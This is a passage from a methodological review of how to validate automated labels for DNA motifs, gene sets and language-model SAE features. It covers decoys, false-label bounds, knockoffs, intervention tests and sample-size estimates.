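| 7. Intervene | Naming something the model does not use | Extra runs of the model |
| 8. Report everything | Showing readers only the successes | Longer supplements |

The first four steps have to come first because they lose most of their value once the analyst has seen the names.

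### Before any name appears

Suppose an analyst notes that a DNA pattern has the core GGAA, a T-rich stretch on one side, and 40% of its seqlets in one family of repeats. If a database search then returns an ETS-family motif, which shares the GGAA core, the analyst still has to explain the T-rich stretch and the repeats. An analyst who saw the ETS name first could easily dismiss both as noise. For a language-model feature, the description should cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and the tokens that follow them. A language model can write this description if the prompt doesn't mention the hypothesis.

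Fixing the search means writing down the database release, similarity measure, minimum overlap and threshold for a motif search, or the explainer, prompt and choice of examples for automated feature labels. Choosing these usually takes trial and error, which researchers should do on data they will not use later. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how to test automated discoveries, describes a similar division of texts, with 60% for training SAEs, 20% for linking each feature to a concept, and 20% for testing the link. A link that fits the second group only by chance would do no better than chance on the third.

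The list of possible labels should include known artefacts, as the ChromBPNet reports do with enzyme bias. For a language model, these include dull explanations such as "one particular token" or "the first token of a text". Rubinov (2023) gives the general reason in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*. Almost any hypothesis beats a "strawman" model that leaves out known facts, so researchers should compare it with a "benchmark" model that includes them. His toy example is the brain's resemblance to the universe, which also has billions of interacting elements. The resemblance may look significant against a weak null model, but probably not against one that includes the known structure of neural circuits. Rubinov estimates that this kind of circular analysis has affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over a decade.

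### Gene sets and the option of "no label"

The best evidence on whether a language model will decline to give a name comes from gene sets, which are lists of genes that an experiment has grouped together. To find what function the genes share, biologists usually run an enrichment analysis, an overlap test like the one Kendiukhov used, against a catalogue of functions such as the Gene Ontology. This resembles a motif search. Biologists can also ask a language model to name the function, which resembles automated labelling, so gene sets allow a direct comparison of the two methods.

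Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, asked GPT-4 to give each gene set a name and a confidence score from 0 to 1. They told it to answer "system of unrelated proteins" instead if its confidence was 0. They tested it on real sets from the Gene Ontology, on mixtures in which random genes replaced half of each set, and on entirely random sets. In an earlier version of the paper, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported testing 100 sets of each kind.

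| Gene sets | GPT-4 | Enrichment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Medium or high confidence for 96% | Always found the right function |
| Half random | Lower confidence than for real sets | Nearly always returned a function |
| Entirely random | Named 13%, declined 87% | Returned a function for 27% |
| 300 clusters from experiments | Named 135 | Returned a function for 229 |

With only 100 random sets, the true rate at which GPT-4 names them could be from about 7% to 21%. Partly random sets were harder to detect. In one example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's confidence was 0.92 for the real set, 0.80 for the half-random one and 0 for the random one. The other four models they tested were falsely confident about random sets. Enrichment analysis had an unfair advantage on the real sets, because the answers came from the catalogue it searched.

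Hu and colleagues added these controls after the first version of their paper (2023), in which they reported no test on random sets and acknowledged implicitly assuming that every gene set from a biological study has a coherent function. Without the random sets, nobody could have distinguished GPT-4's useful caution from the other models' false confidence.

GPT-4's caution also doesn't hold for every prompt. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, adapted the method to ask GPT-4o for up to five functions per set. They gradually replaced the genes in 4,146 Gene Ontology sets with random ones. Even when every gene was random, GPT-4o returned at least 99% of the names it could have given, and its average confidence fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. Asking for up to five functions clearly doesn't encourage a model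 to give none, but Hu and colleagues used a different model as well as a different prompt, so either could be responsible.

Tan and colleagues got much better results by testing the names externally. They converted descriptions of genes and functions into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then checked whether the genes in the set were closer to the proposed function than other genes were. The share of names that passed fell from 83.2% for real sets to 43.2% for half-random sets and 6.4% for random sets. The low rate for random sets is reassuring because GPT-4o had chosen each name to suit the same genes used in the test, which could have made the names more likely to pass.

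### Making decoys

Random gene sets are decoys. They have no common function, so any name given to them is false. Motif searches and feature labelling need their own kinds of decoy, and each kind tests a different part of the procedure.

To test the motif search alone, an analyst can shuffle the columns of each learned pattern. This keeps each column's letter frequencies but changes the order of the columns. Shuffling does not work for a run of As, which looks the same afterward. It also breaks up the stretches of uninformative columns that real patterns often have at their edges, so it's better to shuffle only the core. The analyst should discard any shuffled pattern that still resembles the original.

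Networks with random weights can reveal errors in extraction and clustering, which shuffled motifs miss because they enter the procedure after those steps. The analyst extracts patterns from the random network in the same way as from the trained one and puts the patterns through the same search. A stricter control is a network trained on data in which the experimental results have been randomly reassigned to the DNA sequences, so that it goes through training but has nothing real to learn. In language models, a random network's features can get accurate labels, so these decoys show how often a good label appears without any learning, not how often a label is false.

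To test the explainer with shuffled activations, the analyst keeps a feature's activation strengths but assigns them to randomly chosen tokens, so the examples have nothing in common. An explainer that still finds a theme will probably find one in any set of examples. This test may be too easy, though, since a meaningless feature can still respond to texts that look somewhat alike. Random directions in the model's activity make a harder test because they respond to real properties of the text.

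In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) show how much the choice of decoy matters. They simulated 100 sets of fruit-fly X chromosomes that evolved without natural selection. They then scanned these for signs of selection, as researchers do with real genomes, and listed the genes at the highest-scoring points, 43 per set on average. Every gene on these lists was a false positive. Enrichment analysis nevertheless found at least one significant category for 77 of the 100 lists, and 5.19 categories per list on average. When they drew 50 genes at random from the chromosome, only 34% of the lists had a significant category.

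The difference arose because the scan did not pick genes evenly. High scores clustered along the chromosome, and long genes were more likely to contain one. Random lists lacked these biases, so using them as decoys would have understated the rate of false results by more than half. A decoy should therefore go through every step that could give a meaningless pattern some structure.

Pavlidis and colleagues also wrote out stories a researcher might tell about the three top genes in the first simulation. One gene, CG15211, is less active during starvation and responds to light, so it could have helped flies from Africa adapt to European food supplies and day length. Another interacts with two genes that earlier studies had reported to be under selection. The stories are based on real published facts, but the selection they seem to explain never happened. Most genes do something important, so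 an analyst can find a plausible story in the literature for almost any list.

### From decoys to an estimate of false labels

Suppose a procedure labels 600 of 1,000 features and 200 of 1,000 decoys. If every feature were as meaningless as a decoy, about 200 would get a label, so at most 200 of the 600 labels, or a third, should be false.

The 400 unlabelled features allow a tighter bound. Decoys go unlabelled 80% of the time. If 500 features were decoy-like, they would account for all 400 unlabelled features, so there can't be many more than 500. At a rate of 20%, those 500 features would receive 100 labels, which is 17% of the 600. In general, if L is the share of features with a label and d is the share of decoys with one, then

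false share of labels ≤ d(1 − L) / (L(1 − d)).

Here the bound is (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.17. It assumes the worst case, in which every meaningful feature gets a label. Positive controls can replace this assumption with a measurement. If 80% of features with a known meaning get a label, then about 333 of the 1,000 features are decoy-like, and about 67 of the 600 labels (11%) are false.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

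- Meaningless features get labels as often as the decoys do. If their true rate were 50% instead of 20%, up to 400 of the 600 labels could be false.
- The explainer, or the analyst, does not know which items are decoys.
- The samples are large enough. With 1,000 features and 1,000 decoys, sampling error could raise the bound from 17% to about 22%.
- "False" means that a meaningless feature received a label. A real HNF4A motif with the name HNF4G does not count, nor does an artefact that the network has learned.

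The same formula applies to the 300 experimental gene clusters. GPT-4 named 45% of them and 13% of the random sets, so up to 18% of its names could belong to clusters without a common function. For enrichment analysis, the bound is 11%, even though it named more of the random sets, because it left so few experimental clusters unnamed that few of them could lack a common function.

Both bounds depend on random sets being good stand-ins for meaningless clusters, and random genes are probably too easy a control for clusters that come from real measurements. If the 77% rate from the fruit-fly simulations applied to enrichment analysis here, the formula would allow every name from that method to be false. The rate does not transfer directly, because it comes from a different kind of gene list and a wider range of categories.

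Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used decoys called knockoffs, one for each feature. A knockoff imitates its feature's correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. Enkhbayar trained a classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews from 512 features of a small language model together with their knockoffs. The statistic W is the weight the classifier gives a feature minus the weight it gives the knockoff, ignoring signs. A meaningless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of clear losers indicates how many of the winners are meaningless. The method picks the lowest threshold t for which

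(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

The test kept 129 features, so at most 11 features lost by the same margin. The guarantee requires a good model of how the features vary together, and Enkhbayar approximated this with a normal distribution, a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero. He concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. That goes too far, because a feature can fail for lack of evidence or because a similar feature has taken its place in the classifier. The test also assesses only a feature's relevance to film reviews and does not check any label.

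### Cases chosen to break the label

A procedure can reject every decoy and still give real patterns the wrong names. The next step is to find cases where the proposed label and its closest rival make different predictions. For a DNA pattern with two candidate names, these are sequences that score highly for one motif but not the other. For a feature labelled "legal language" whose closest rival is "numbered clauses", they include legal texts without numbered clauses.

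A name for a gene set can fail by covering too few of its genes or too many others. Hu and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of genes in both the cluster and the named set by the number in either. When they required at least 20%, only 21 of GPT-4's 135 names remained, along with 4 of the 229 from enrichment analysis. Most of the names were therefore loose descriptions, even where a decoy test would not have rejected them.

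Checking a name against existing databases can catch factual errors, but it favours names the databases support. *GeneAgent* describes a system that automatically checks GPT-4's gene-set names this way. Its developers acknowledge that the names can still differ substantially from the right ones.

### Inserting and deleting motifs

All the steps so far compare a label with observations. An intervention changes the pattern and measures what the model does.

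For an insertion test, the analyst takes several hundred neutral sequences, such as shuffled stretches of genome, and records the network's predictions. The analyst then replaces the letters in the middle of each sequence with the motif and records the predictions again. The average change is the effect of the motif. Inserting shuffled versions of the motif shows how much of the change comes from replacing those letters at all.

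A deletion test takes real sequences that contain the motif and replaces the motif with random letters. A replacement can accidentally create another motif, so the analyst should average the results over several replacements. As a control, the analyst does the same to a stretch of equal length elsewhere in the sequence.

The two tests can disagree. In this invented example, the network predicts 100 reads for a neutral sequence.

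| What the network has learned | Effect of inserting one copy | Effect of deleting one copy from a real site |
|---|---|---|
| The motif works alone | 100 → 300 | 300 → 100 |
| The motif needs a partner next to it | 100 → 105 | 300 → 105 |
| Either of two copies is enough | 100 → 300 | 310 → 300 |

An analyst who ran only the insertion test would reject the motif in the second row, and one who ran only the deletion test would reject the motif in the third. A positive result in either test shows that the network uses the pattern in the sequences tested.

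Inserting a motif into a sequence and measuring the change in the model's prediction doesn't show that the motif's name is right. HNF4A and HNF4G have nearly the same motif, so inserting it can't reveal which protein binds there. The test also doesn't show that the pattern is biological. If a network has learned Tn5's preferred sequence, inserting that sequence will raise the predicted number of fragment ends, and deleting it will lower the number. An artefact that the model relies on will pass any test that only measures how the model's predictions change.

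Only new measurements can settle these points. Removing the HNF4A protein from cells and measuring again would help to distinguish it from HNF4G. A second type of experiment can expose an artefact of the first, as in the Codebook project. These experiments cost far more than running a network, so it makes sense to save them for patterns that have passed every other check.

### Suppressing and amplifying features

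Researchers can test a feature's label in a language model by suppressing the feature, which means subtracting its contribution from the model's activity, or by amplifying it, which means adding more. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports how often such tests support a label that has already passed a decoy test. The researchers linked each SAE feature in two small Pythia models to the next token that was most over-represented where the feature was active, and accepted the link if that token was more than four times as common there as overall.

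They tried this test on 16 decoys, four for each of the four layers they studied: a random direction, a feature with scrambled coordinates, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 failed, as they should. But even if they had been a random sample of all possible decoys, zero passes out of 16 would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to 17%.

The researchers then suppressed the features with the strongest links and measured the rise in the model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. If ΔL₁ is the rise where the linked token comes next and ΔL₂ is the rise everywhere else, the test statistic is

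S = (ΔL₁ − ΔL₂) / standard error of the difference.

They counted a link as supported if S was above 1.96 and ΔL₁ was positive. For example, rises of 0.30 and 0.02 with a standard error of 0.10 give S = 2.8, which passes. Of 405 features, 45% passed, compared with only 0.5% of control features that were about as active but were linked to other tokens. The links therefore carry information about what the features do, but more than half failed a direct test.

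Some of the failures may come from the test itself. As positive controls, the researchers suppressed directions they had calculated to affect the linked token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these controls but supported 40% of the features, so weak detection explains only a small part of the gap there. In the larger model, suppressing the calculated directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the controls could not validate the test. A second test, which amplified features where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of them, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

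Suppressing a feature tests whether a prediction depends on it, but other features can produce the same effect and hide its contribution. Amplifying a feature shows what it can do when it is stronger than usual, which may differ from what it normally does. A strong push in almost any direction will change the output, so the control should be an equally strong push in a random direction. Both tests measure a feature's effects, whereas a label such as "texts about Olympic athletes" describes when the feature is active. The label can therefore be correct even if suppressing the feature changes nothing.

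### What to report

The report should give the database release or the full prompt, the threshold, the number of patterns that entered the search, and the share of decoys that received a name. It should include the unmatched patterns, as tables or example texts, so that others can search again when the databases have grown. It should also list any tests that the researchers could not run. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists 191 of the 600 selected features as untestable because the linked token was too rare in the remaining texts.

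Runner-up names matter because the best name is often not the top-ranked one. Hu and colleagues describe a cluster of 16 interacting proteins whose most significant result in enrichment analysis was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion". The catalogue lists only five genes under that function, and three of them were in the cluster. "Protein ubiquitination", lower on the list, covered eight of the 16 and was close to the name that GPT-4 proposed. A reader who saw only the top result would miss the better one.

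Reporting a tie need not take much space. For the four-way tie in the E2F6 experiment, the entry could be "T-box motif, four factors tied, MGA preferred because it forms a complex with E2F6".

### Millions of features

A program can carry out the first five steps, even for millions of features. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, labelling 1,000 decoys costs about 20 cents. The tests designed for a particular label are expensive, but they need only be run on a sample if the aim is to estimate how many labels are wrong.

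To estimate a share p to within a margin e with 95% confidence, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

In the worst case, p = 0.5, a margin of 5 percentage points requires n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 labels. This number is practically the same for 100,000 features as for 16 million. At 15 minutes per label, a person could check the sample in about 96 hours. A margin of 3 points requires 1,068 labels. To show that fewer than 1% of labels fail, it is enough to check 299 randomly chosen labels and find no failures.

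The formula assumes that the labels are independent, but labels for related features often aren't. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that 45% of features were supported, with a 95% interval of 29% to 58%. The interval is wide because many features shared a linked token. If the 405 features had been independent, it would have been about 40% to 50%. The actual interval is three times as wide, so the sample carried about as much information as 45 independent features. Choosing features with different labels reduces this problem. Researchers who want separate error rates for rare and common features, or for labels with high and low scores, need a full sample of each group.

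A sample estimates the error rate of a collection but does not identify which labels are wrong. If 100 features in a million concern deception, a random sample of 385 will most likely contain none of them. Anyone who plans to use those features to monitor a model has to test all 100, which would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each.
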